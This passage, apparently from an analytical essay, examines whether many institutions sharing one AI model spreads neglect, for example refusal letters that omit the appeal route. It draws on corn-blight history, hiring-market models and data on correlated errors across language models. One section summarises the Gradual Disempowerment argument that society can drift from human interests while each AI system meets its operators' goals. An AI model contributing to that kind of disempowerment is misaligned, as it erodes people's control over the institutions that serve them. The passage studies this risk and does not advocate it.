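Differences in motive may provide that reason. In the two-task model, v is how much the people doing the work care about an attribute that nobody pays them for. Suppose five hospitals have their own staff write the letters, and v is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 at the different hospitals. Suppose also that every hospital rewards speed and accuracy at a rate of 1, and that g, the degree to which one task interferes with the other, is 0.5. The staff at the two hospitals with the lowest v then put no effort into appeal information, and the staff at the other three put in about 0.13, 0.40 and 0.67, which makes the average across all five 0.24.

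If one developer with a v of 0.6, the average of the five, now supplies the letters for all five hospitals under the same rewards, every hospital gets an effort of 0.13. Average effort falls by almost half, although average concern for readers is unchanged. This is because effort can't go below zero. Staff with a v of 0.2 put in no less effort than staff with a v of 0.4, while the most conscientious staff put in much more than the average.

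The developer's v could also be high, and if it were 1, all five hospitals would get 0.67. If it is equally likely to match the v of any of the five staffs, the expected effort is 0.24, the same as before. But where two of the five hospitals used to tell their patients nothing about appeals, there is now a two-in-five chance that all five tell them nothing. This is perhaps the clearest sense in which a shared model turns scattered failings into a general one, and it can happen even if the developer is no more callous than the staffs it replaced.

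The argument that sharing also makes things worse on average requires the developer's v to be low or at best middling. One reason to expect this is that the developer's engineers never meet the patient or the hospital clerk, whereas the clerk may have spoken to the patient and will answer the phone if the patient calls in confusion. On the other hand, an engineer who does care can improve millions of letters in a day, so an hour of their work achieves far more than it would at a single hospital. I expect that advantage to be greatest for general wording and smallest for deadlines and office addresses, which someone has to look up for each institution.

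In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument about what human staff supply without being asked. They hold that states and economies serve people's interests partly through deliberate control, such as voting, and partly because they can't run without people. Officials use their judgement when they apply a rule. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and a government can't go too far in mistreating the population it recruits them from. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underrate the protection that comes from being needed because they have never lived without it. They add that governments may be attracted to AI partly because a well-controlled system doesn't challenge authority out of personal conviction.

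The clerk who adds a line about the appeals panel to a refusal uses a very small amount of this discretion. Once software writes the letters, that line disappears even though nobody at the hospital decided to drop it, and every figure the hospital tracks may improve in the same month. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar on a much larger scale. In their account, a society can drift away from what people want even while each AI system meets the goals its operators gave it.

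Their argument is about replacing people with machines, though, and ten different models would replace the clerk just as one would. It supports the sharing view only if separately built systems keep some of the variety that the clerks had. If competition drives every developer's effort on appeals to zero, that variety disappears whether or not the institutions share a model. Clerks also wouldn't necessarily correct the neglect. The doctors in the American cost-ranking case had the authority to depart from the algorithm's ranking, but they did little to correct its neglect of need.

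Variety among institutions also lets people move to a better one. A patient whose hospital never explains its decisions may be able to ask for a referral to one that does, and a small business can move its account to a bank that tells customers how to contest a refusal. If the institutions share a model, the patient or the business gets the same letter after moving. People lose this option only if they had a choice to begin with. A tenant who claims housing benefit deals with one council, and couldn't have taken the claim to a better one under polyculture either.

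Outside help could fail in the same way. The tenant might take the letter to an advice charity that uses the same model to explain official letters to its clients. A model that omits appeals when it writes a refusal could easily omit them again when it summarises one. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that states, markets and culture can't be relied on to correct one another when the same pressures act on all three.

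### The corn blight of 1970

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where hybrid corn is a real case with most of these features. Seed companies produce hybrid corn seed by crossing two inbred lines, and they have to stop the mother plants from fertilising themselves. They used to do this by detasseling, or removing the plants' pollen-bearing tassels. Breeders then found a gene that made detasseling unnecessary because it prevented the plants from producing viable pollen. The gene is in the mitochondria, which lie in the cytoplasm, outside the cell's nucleus. Breeders called the trait Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. A seed gets its cytoplasm from its mother, so every seed from these plants carried the gene.

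The market immediately rewarded the corn described in *The Next Pandemic Could Strike Crops, Not People* (Sidik, 2023), which was very easy for seed companies to produce and popular with farmers for its high yields. By the 1970s, up to 90% of the corn grown in the United States had this genetic basis. Nobody had a comparable reason to pay for resistance to southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that had seldom done much economic damage. According to the National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, breeders generally assume that selecting for high yield will bring enough resistance to such minor diseases.

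The gene turned out to make corn more susceptible to a new race of the fungus. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, traces this race to a mutation that scientists found in the Philippines in 1961 and that first appeared in the Corn Belt in 1969. The next spring was unusually warm and wet. Bruns puts the loss at 15% of the crop, worth $1.0 billion at the time, and *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* puts it at about 16%, or about $8 billion in today's money. Even with a 16% loss, most of the corn with the shared weakness survived.

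In 1969 American farmers grew hybrids from many inbred lines, although hybrids bred from six of those lines covered at least 71% of the corn land. The National Academies report that the fungus spread over many varieties, so a farmer who had planted several kinds of corn could still have the same cytoplasm in every field. They add that genetic uniformity doesn't by itself make a crop vulnerable, and that quite dissimilar plants can be vulnerable together if they share one trait that exposes them. Institutions that get their letter software from different suppliers would be in much the same position if the suppliers had all built on one foundation model.

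Researchers could tell that the shared component was responsible because they changed it and kept everything else the same. Before the epidemic, plant pathologists in Wisconsin were studying a related disease, yellow leaf blight. They planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except that some had Texas cytoplasm and some didn't. Only the plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *History No. 2 Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn csm T Visual* (2025). It would be useful to run the same kind of experiment on the letters, changing only the shared component.

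The sharing was itself a product of incentives, as an advocate of the incentive view can fairly reply. Every seed company wanted to save the same labour, and none had a reason to pick a different cytoplasm for the sake of variety. But saving labour didn't require a cytoplasm with this particular weakness. Seed companies first escaped the blight by going back to ordinary cytoplasm and detasseling. Gracen and Grogan (1974), in *Diversity and Suitability for Hybrid Production*, report that breeders also knew of other male-sterile cytoplasms that resisted the new race, and were already bringing them into commercial seed. Had the industry used several of these in the 1960s, it could have had most of the savings with much less of the crop at risk. In this case, the companies neglected the disease because of their incentives, but that neglect did so much damage in a single year largely because they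 shared a cytoplasm.

A corn fungus spreads from field to field, and faster when the next field is as vulnerable as the last, but a missing paragraph in a hospital's letter doesn't remove one from a bank's. Whatever part of the 1970 loss came from contagion therefore has no obvious counterpart in the letters, and the case for the sharing view there has to rest on the loss of variety alone.

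## The view that shared models do less harm than critics say

Raghavan, who began the formal study of monoculture with Kleinberg, is also one of its main defenders. He and Hedden accept the result he proved with Kleinberg, in which two firms end up with worse hires because both adopt the better ranking. But they think such losses are modest, and that the more common complaint, about people whom every employer turns away, rests on a mistake about how hiring works. They also argue that one algorithm made by combining many could do better than the many used separately. Nearly all of this concerns jobs, so its relevance to the letters depends on how closely appeal information resembles a job.

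### Why equally many people go without

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the critics' claim that if one firm rejects a person under monoculture, every other firm will too. They reply that the firms have jobs to fill, so once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the second moves down the same list and hires the runner-up. As long as the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a model.

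Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, with Firm 1 choosing first. Suppose every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C goes without a job when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible orders, or a third of the time. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C goes without a job when Firm 1 ranks someone else first (four of its six rankings) and Firm 2 prefers the other remaining candidate to C (three of its six). This happens in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs, which is also a third.

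Separate algorithms can also leave a strong candidate without a job. Suppose 90 firms with one job each choose from 100 candidates. If the firms share a ranking, only the bottom ten candidates go without a job. If each firm uses its own algorithm, the same person is very unlikely to be in the bottom ten on all 90 lists, but a candidate can come second on every list and still get nothing if each list has a different person at the top.

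The effect on whole groups depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If each algorithm ranks some racial or religious group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to shut one group out, while separate algorithms with different biases may accept some members of every group. If none is that extreme, a shared algorithm can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture of separate ones still could. Hedden and Raghavan don't think either assumption is obviously more realistic. Separate algorithms may also all be biased against the same group, as the American cost-ranking tools probably were, in which case variety offers little protection.

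Critics could also worry that the same people will lose every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer with another small case. Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so A and C get the jobs. The next year both firms reverse their rankings, and A and C get the jobs again. B loses both times under polyculture, even though both firms changed their opinions of A and C. Under a shared ranking, the person left without a job always changes when the person ranked last changes.

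A subtler complaint is that separate algorithms seem to give most people some chance of a job, whereas a shared one decides in advance who will get one. Some philosophers think fairness requires chances in proportion to people's claims. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it does when some candidates are better qualified than others. Even if it does, they say, spreading chances among more people needn't make a system fairer. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first for certain is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

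The arithmetic assumes that firms fill their jobs, and under monoculture they may not. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study firms that see the same scores and have time for only a few interviews. Suppose two firms can interview one person each, and the two best candidates would pass with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If both firms interview the top candidate, they hire at most one person. If one firm interviews the runner-up instead, they can expect 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 hires. That firm gains as well, because it has a 0.6 chance of hiring the runner-up and would have had at most an even chance of hiring the top candidate. Baek and colleagues find that when there are many firms and few interviews, firms that respond to one another in this way come close to the highest possible number of hires. But each firm has to know whom its rivals are interviewing,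 and it could need hundreds of observations to work that out from its own records. Hedden and Raghavan mention this kind of congestion as a small caveat, but it is probably a larger one where firms follow their software's list without asking who else has it.

Some screening software passes everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, however many people that is. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers. The vendor's models score applicants from 0 to 1 on how they play a set of online games, and the analysis treats a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. When the threshold is fixed, rejecting one applicant doesn't open a place for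 another, so sharing a model can increase the number of people whom every employer screens out.

Hedden and Raghavan answer that what matters is who gets a job in the end. A team that misses the play-offs still had a chance of the championship when the season began, and an applicant whom the software screens out had a chance while preparing the application. They allow that an interview can have some value even to someone who doesn't get the job, as practice or encouragement. That concession does little to weaken their argument about hiring, but it would weaken the argument more in the case of the letters, because an appeal mainly offers a second look.

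### Many noisy scores or one

Even if sharing doesn't change how many people find work, it may change which people do. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extend Kleinberg and Raghavan's two-firm model to a market with many firms and applicants. Each applicant has a true value that is the same for every firm, but firms see only a score, which is the true value plus random noise. Under monoculture all firms use the same score for an applicant, while under polyculture each firm has its own score, with separately drawn noise. Applicants rank the firms at random, and there are fewer jobs than applicants.

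Peng and Garg assume that the market settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they already have. In their model, this means that all firms have the same cutoff, at the level that exactly fills the jobs, and applicants join their favourite firm among those where they clear it. Under monoculture an applicant gets a job if their only score clears the cutoff, and under polyculture if their best score does. Having many scores makes any given cutoff easier to clear, so the cutoff must be higher under polyculture for the same number of people to get jobs.

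Whether judging people by their best score works well depends on how large the rare errors get. Suppose the noise in each score is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, and Alice's true value is 0.6 while Bob's is 0.5. On a single score, Bob beats Alice about 40% of the time. If 25 firms score them separately, Alice and Bob will probably each get at least one score that is almost half a point too high. Because these errors are nearly equal, Bob's best score beats Alice's only about 3% of the time.

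Peng and Garg prove that with enough firms, those in a polyculture hire almost exactly the best applicants, however badly each firm judges. The result requires noise with a light tail, such as the ordinary bell curve, where very large errors are so rare that the largest of many errors is predictable. Adding firms doesn't help under monoculture, because all firms share one score for each applicant.

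Peng and Garg (2024) prove in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that the result reverses in a similar model of college admissions when the noise is heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x, for any x above 1, and Alice's true value is one point higher than Bob's. If Alice needs an error of more than 2 to clear the cutoff, Bob needs one of more than 3, and their chances are 1/2 and 1/3. As the number of colleges grows, the cutoff has to rise, because otherwise lucky errors would push more students over it than there are places. Once Alice needs an error of more than 100 and Bob one of more than 101, their chances at any one college are 1% and about 0.99%. In the limit, every student has the same chance of a place. For some noise distributions with intermediate tails, such as the exponential, adding colleges seems to make little difference.

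The accuracy argument against shared models therefore depends on how large employers' worst mistakes are. Employers who are usually slightly wrong about candidates add useful variety. But if employers occasionally mistake a mediocre candidate for a genius, a large number of them will together hire many such candidates.

Successful applicants can do better when firms share an algorithm. A score that clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, so in Peng and Garg's model everybody who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. Under polyculture, an applicant may clear the cutoff only at a firm they like much less. For some good applicants, sharing raises the chance of getting their first choice but lowers the chance of getting any job. Applying to more firms also helps less under monoculture, because every application gets the same score. This benefits people who can't apply everywhere.

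*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of these predictions in which language models ranked real résumés in simulated job markets. Applicants who got jobs came closest to their first choices when every firm used the same model. In that market, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with about a sevenfold increase when firms ranked people at random. Judged by human ratings of the applicants, firms that used language models did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies. The errors of those models overlap more than the errors of a random selection, but in this comparison the firms gained more from accuracy than they lost from the overlap.

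### What firms can lose by choosing for themselves

Peng and Garg compare two markets in which firms have no choice of method. Hedden and Raghavan object that a real firm can drop the shared ranking if a private one serves it better, and they cite a theorem on how much harm can survive that freedom. It comes from Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg. Raghavan's co-author is Jon Kleinberg.)

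In their model, any number of firms choose among any number of rankings, some shared and some private. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest person still available on its list. Welfare is the total value of the people they hire. The price of anarchy compares the best possible assignment of rankings to firms with the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a state in which no firm would gain by changing its ranking alone:

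price of anarchy = (welfare under the best assignment) ÷ (welfare in the worst equilibrium)

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that firms that each act in their own interest together get at least half of the value that the available rankings could have given them.

The proof divides the people whom the firms would hire under the best assignment into two groups. Some are "snatched", meaning that at equilibrium an earlier firm would already have hired them. The others would still be free when their firm's turn came. If the snatched people account for at least half of the best total, the firms have at least that half at equilibrium because they hired those people. Otherwise, the free people account for more than half. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it uses under the best assignment and expect to hire somebody at least as good as the free person it would have hired. No firm gains by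 switching at equilibrium, so together the firms must already have more than half of the best total.

The step about switching requires rankings that are at least as likely to put any two people in the right order as in the wrong one, whatever the rest of the list looks like. Many standard models of noise meet this condition, but biased rankings may not. Kleinberg and colleagues measure how badly rankings violate it with a number δ, from 0 up to 1, and prove a weaker bound of 1 + 1/(1 − δ)². If a ranking can be twice as likely to get a pair wrong as right, δ is 0.5 and the bound is 5. If rankings can be biased without limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

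A factor of 2 alone isn't very reassuring, since losing half the value of its hires would ruin many firms. Kleinberg and colleagues show that losses can come arbitrarily close to half, but their example is contrived. In it, two candidates have almost equal value and the others have none. Every firm uses a ranking that reliably finds only one of the two, although another ranking would have found both. Hedden and Raghavan expect ordinary losses to be much smaller. The case of two firms and three candidates, where the firms lost less than half a percent by sharing, fits that expectation.

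### Pooling many algorithms into one

A shared algorithm could be an ensemble that combines all the algorithms firms would otherwise have used and gives every firm the combined ranking. Hedden and Raghavan tried this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each score was the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under ordinary monoculture, all the firms saw the same noisy score for each candidate, and under polyculture each firm saw its own. Under ensemble monoculture, they all saw the average of the polyculture firms' scores. In one version the firms took turns to hire one person each, and in another each filled ten jobs at once. Over 1,000 runs, firms hired the best people under the ensemble in every case tested, with polyculture close behind and ordinary monoculture somewhat further back.

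The ensemble did well because averaging reduces noise. With 25 firms, the average of their independent scores has an error of 0.5 / √25 = 0.1, and every firm can use that average. A firm in the polyculture has to rely on a single score with an error of 0.5. The ordinary monoculture did worst because it had only one score per candidate, while the others had many. The ensemble firms also agreed completely, so agreement between firms doesn't explain the ordinary monoculture's poor result.

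Averaging the scores of real algorithms would reduce error less, because their errors overlap. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and that algorithms often learn from the same data. If half the variance of the noise came from such common errors, the average of 25 scores would still have an error of about 0.36. Common errors weaken polyculture too, so the differences among all three systems shrink.

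Pooling also can't supply information that none of the algorithms has. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual but good qualifications, and several firms train their models on the same random sample of 1,000 past applicants. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains nobody from the group. Cohen and colleagues show that every model trained on such a sample may reject the group's members, however many models there are, and that no training method can prevent this without more data. Reducing that chance to 1% would take a sample about 4.6 times as large.

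Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that pooling is practical. One firm's algorithm might rely on a personality test and another's on social media pages, and collecting both for everyone could cost more than it is worth. Pooling the judgement of hiring managers would mean asking every manager about the candidates, which might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. They instead argue that competition limits the harm. If a shared algorithm overlooks good people, a firm that selects differently can hire them, so a shared algorithm that lasts must overlook few.

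A pool could in principle work even better for the letters than it does for hiring. The builder could take the best version of each paragraph from ten models, so every reader could get an explanation of appeals even if only one model wrote one. But if the builder judges paragraphs only by what institutions pay for, the explanation is no more likely to appear in the pooled letter than in any other.

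### Systems that stop learning

Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared system may stop learning. A hiring platform shows recruiters the candidates they are likely to find interesting. If the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a good candidate, the platform moves that person down the list, fewer recruiters see the profile, and the platform may never correct its mistake. Such a platform exploits (chooses whatever looks best now) without exploring (trying uncertain options to learn about them). When everyone relies on one system that only exploits, a whole society can miss a good option that separate systems might have found by chance.

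To study this, they use a bandit problem, a standard model named after slot machines. Two options each have a fixed, unknown success rate, and everyone starts with the same few trial results. People then arrive one at a time and pick the option with the better average so far. Under monoculture, each person sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, people are split into k groups, and each person sees only the initial results and those of their own group. At the end, an observer pools the results of all the groups, and the system has failed if the better option doesn't come out ahead.

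Suppose a good restaurant pleases 70% of its customers and a mediocre one pleases 50%. Of the first four customers at each, however, the good restaurant pleased one and the mediocre restaurant pleased two, so everyone now goes to the mediocre restaurant. Its average will probably settle near 50%, while the good restaurant's stays at 25% because nobody goes there. If there are several separate groups of diners, one group may have so many bad meals at the mediocre restaurant that it tries the good one again and stays.

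Hedden and Raghavan show in Theorem 1 that over a long enough time, monoculture is more likely to fail than polyculture, whatever the two success rates are. Let w be the probability that a single group gets stuck on the worse option, given the initial trials. A monoculture is one group, so its probability of failure approaches w. In a polyculture, if at least one group settles on the better option while others stay with the worse one, the observer eventually sees enough results from both to tell which is better. In the long run, polyculture therefore fails only if all k groups get stuck, which has probability w to the power k. If w is 0.6, one group gets stuck 60% of the time, and five groups all get stuck about 8% of the time.

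The theorem is about what the observer can learn. The groups that got stuck are still eating at the mediocre restaurant, and they will benefit only if somebody collects the results and tells them.

Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons to think the problem is milder in practice. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show some results that they don't expect to be the best, to learn from how users respond. Even without such experiments, a system can learn enough if people's tastes differ, if some users ignore its recommendations, or if a few like taking risks. In hiring, firms can't all take the top candidate, so most of them have to try a lower-ranked one.

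Another simulation tested the argument about hiring, with 100 candidates, 200 rounds, and firms that always hired whoever looked best to them. Firms still hired better people under polyculture than under ordinary monoculture, and an observer could better identify the best candidates afterwards, so competition for candidates didn't remove the problem. When firms used an ensemble that pooled their initial information, they hired much better people than under either system, and the observer was about as well informed as under polyculture.

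Experiments help only with results that somebody records. A developer that tests different letters and keeps the quickest and most accurate will learn nothing about appeals, even if some of the letters explain them perfectly. Under polyculture, an outsider might at least be able to compare letters that explain appeals with letters that don't.

### How far the defence reaches

The exclusion argument doesn't apply to the letters, because appeal notices aren't limited in number as jobs are. Every deployment can omit the notices at once, so the number of readers who don't get one can rise from a few to all of them.

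Hedden and Raghavan grant that film awards are an exception, but even there they expect juries that shared a ranking to start choosing different winners, because nobody would watch a second ceremony with the same results. Drug companies that shared an algorithm would likewise avoid pursuing the same compound, since only one of them can patent it. A hospital has no comparable reason to write a different letter from the bank's, because few patients will compare the two and the hospital loses nothing if they match.

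Scarcity may still limit the harm of not telling people how to appeal in some cases. If a treatment programme has ten places and a patient wins one on appeal, another patient may lose it, so telling everyone how to appeal changes who gets treated more than how many do. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about lending, where creditors have roughly fixed sums to lend. But an appeal that corrects a mistake gives the place to the person with the better claim. And if the law entitles every qualifying tenant to housing benefit, a tenant who wins an appeal doesn't reduce anyone else's entitlement.

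Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because they are structured differently from hiring. For example, if a diagnostic program misses a disease, a second hospital using the same program will probably miss it too, and no other patient benefits from the mistake.

The bound of 2 covers only the value of the hires to the firms. Suppose somebody proved the same bound for hospitals that buy letter software and care only about its speed and accuracy. The proof would show that if no hospital wants to switch software, switching offers them little of what they value. This reasoning doesn't extend to appeals, because these hospitals would gain nothing by switching to software whose letters included the appeal route, even if it were free. The price of anarchy could be exactly 1, the best possible figure, in a country where no letter mentioned appeals.

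The argument from competition fails for the same reason. A firm that notices an overlooked candidate gets a good employee, but a hospital that adds the missing paragraph gets more appeals to handle.

The finding about persistence does carry over. When banks' letters differ, a customer who applies to enough banks will eventually get a letter that explains how to contest a refusal, and people with time and money can apply to more banks. A shared model removes their advantage, though it may do so by leaving the explanation out of every letter.

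Defenders of shared models have another reply, which doesn't depend on places being scarce. If separately built models would also leave out the appeal route, the institutions are no worse off in this respect for sharing one.

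## How few models serve most institutions and how alike those models are

The hospitals, banks and councils in the letters example all use one model. Real institutions are less uniform, but many depend on the same few suppliers, and models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes. The degree of monoculture depends on what one counts.

### What the concentration figures count

The best official figures are for British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed firms four times, most recently for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers and other firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems firms rated highly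 material, their share rose from 35% to 53%. The regulators warn that differences in who responded and what the surveys covered limit comparisons between years.

These percentages measure how much firms get from outside suppliers, not how many suppliers they use. The share could still be 39% if every bank had a different supplier. Wraight (2026) points out in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that the totals also depend heavily on a few respondents, since ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems. Firms rate materiality themselves, so a bank could give its letter-writing software a low rating even though the letters matter a great deal to the people who receive them.

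In the survey, the three largest cloud providers had 79% of reported relationships, but two banks can run quite different models on the same provider's computers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the model providers that firms reported, compared with 73% for cloud and 33% for data. If those three model providers had equal shares, two picked at random from the firms' answers would be the same top-three provider about 6% of the time (0.44² / 3). The same calculation for cloud in the 2026 survey gives 21%.

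The 44% is probably out of date, though. Foundation models made up 17% of AI uses in the 2024 survey, while generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in 2026. The two categories aren't identical, but the change is large, and foundation models come from far fewer companies than older kinds of software.

A worldwide survey shows more concentration because it counts users. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 76% of financial firms in its sample used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. These shares add up to 183%, so the average firm used nearly two of the four, and at least 33% of firms used both OpenAI and Google. Two firms picked at random would both be OpenAI customers about 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). However, one might use the models to write code and the other to write to customers, and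 a firm that tries a model in one office counts as much as a firm that uses it everywhere. Among the 130 regulatory authorities in the sample, 48% used OpenAI's models and 24% used no foundation models at all.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, as of the end of 2025. Almost all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only those three companies and the Chinese developers ran their own models. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose between model providers, while HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for automating office work, selected the model automatically and supported only OpenAI's models.

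The index counts each product once, however many customers it has. Staufer and colleagues also left out software for a single field, such as legal analysis, which would exclude a program that only wrote hospital letters. But their finding suggests that a hospital and a bank with separate suppliers could easily be using the same model family, and they might not know it. Wraight reports that in the 2026 British survey, 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves.

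These figures support a weaker premise than the one in the letters example. A few providers have customers throughout the financial sector, but many firms use more than one of them. Most of these firms also don't let AI handle their correspondence alone. DIGIT reports that 16% of the British firms that completed the full survey used AI agents for automated communication with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. Hospitals and councils may differ from banks in these respects.

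### How often two wrong models give the same wrong answer

Three model families could provide nearly as much variety as three unrelated systems, or hardly more than one, depending on how alike they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the paper with the simulated job markets, also compares models' mistakes. Its data cover 349 models that answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, and 71 models that answered 14,042 on HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University.

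The measure counts how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. It leaves out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions just by being right. HELM questions have three wrong options, so two models that erred at random would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, and the average pair matched 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

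Some of the closest pairs have an obvious explanation. Two of Meta's models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, and one appears to be a version of the other that can also process images. Others are harder to explain, such as Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both missed about 22% of all the HELM questions and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, so a customer who bought both would have gained almost no variety. Neither company has publicly described any connection between them.

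A regression in the same paper separates the effect of a common developer from the effect of accuracy. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions both got wrong. That rate was about 2 percentage points higher if the models had the same developer, and 13.5 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. When both are wrong, two models at that higher accuracy from rival companies would therefore agree more often (about 74%) than two average models from one company (about 62%).

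On Hugging Face, by contrast, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture another 7.6, while the same gain in accuracy added only 5. Shared components clearly matter there, but they don't fully account for the agreement on either leaderboard.

In the résumé test, 20 models from five companies rated each of 60 résumés against each of 30 job descriptions, making 1,800 pairs. There was no answer key, so the researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves and counted the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. The errors of average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Part of this may come from the human ratings, because if a researcher rated a résumé too low, every model would seem to have rated it too high. Again, more accurate models had more similar errors, while sharing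 a developer made no clear difference.

These results are consistent with both the sharing view and the incentive view. Rival developers train on much of the same text, which is a shared component, and compete on many of the same tests, which is a shared incentive. Either could make accurate models more alike.

The newest Anthropic model in the résumé test dates from October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. If the pattern has held, today's leading models overlap even more in the mistakes they still make. They also make fewer mistakes, so the total number they share may have fallen. For example, if two models used to miss the same 30% of questions and gave the same wrong answer to half of them, they shared wrong answers on 15% of the test. If they now miss the same 5% and give the same wrong answer to 80% of those, they share wrong answers on 4% of the test. Neglect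 of the attributes nobody rewards won't necessarily shrink in this way, because a developer can raise a model's test scores for years without making its letters any better at explaining appeals.

### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

The chance rate of a third assumes that each wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen, but in a well-written test one is usually more plausible than the others. Suppose three-quarters of the models that miss a question choose the same wrong answer, and the rest split evenly between the other two. When two models both miss the question, they will then agree 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time even if their errors are independent, which is almost exactly the HELM average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its measure ignores differences in how plausible the wrong answers are and how hard the questions are.

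Jo and colleagues, who include one of that paper's authors, examined how much this matters. In the simplest null model, two independent models that are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ agree with this probability:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two hypothetical models each answer 60% of a test correctly. The formula predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 52% of the questions. But half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each model gets 90% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones, and the models are independent within each half.

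| Questions | Accuracy of each model | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 90% | 82% |
| Hard half | 30% | 58% |
| Whole test, allowing for difficulty | 60% | 70% |
| Whole test, ignoring difficulty | 60% | 52% |

An analyst who ignores question difficulty will see 18 points of excess agreement between two unrelated models. Ignoring it can even reverse the conclusion. If the models agreed on 65% of the questions, their agreement would be 13 points above the simple null model and 5 points below the one that allows for difficulty.

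Nobody tells the analyst which questions are hard, so Jo and colleagues estimate it from the answers. They borrow a formula from educational testing, where it is known as item response theory:

probability of a right answer = Φ(a·θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones. Φ turns a number into a probability. For a model with a θ of 0, a d of 1.28 gives the 90% chance of a correct answer on the easy half, and a d of −0.52 gives the 30% chance on the hard half. Jo and colleagues treat every answer option as a separate item that a model can handle correctly or not, so a tempting wrong option counts as a hard one to avoid. They then subtract the predicted probabilities from the actual results and check whether the differences are correlated between models.

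Their first experiment used the same two leaderboards, with slightly different sets of models. When they assumed that all questions were equally difficult, most pairs of models showed a strong positive correlation. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations were much weaker, and some became slightly negative. Much of the agreement in earlier work could therefore have come from differences in how difficult the questions were.

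The second experiment shows that how alike models appear depends on which other models are in the analysis. Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and should therefore resemble one another. When the analysis included only the forests, their excess correlation almost disappeared. It appeared when they added two other kinds of model, and then 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random. On HELM, OpenAI's models likewise seemed unrelated when analysed alone, but similar once the analysis included other companies' models.

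This happens because difficulty is estimated from whichever models are in the sample. Suppose an analyst has only two models, and both fail the same 40 questions out of 100. The analyst would naturally estimate that those 40 are very hard. If they are, two independent models would fail them too, and there is no excess agreement. Now add 20 unrelated models that each answer half of the 40 correctly. The questions turn out to be only moderately hard, and two independent models would both fail about 10 of them, not 40. A sample of similar models can therefore hide how similar they are.

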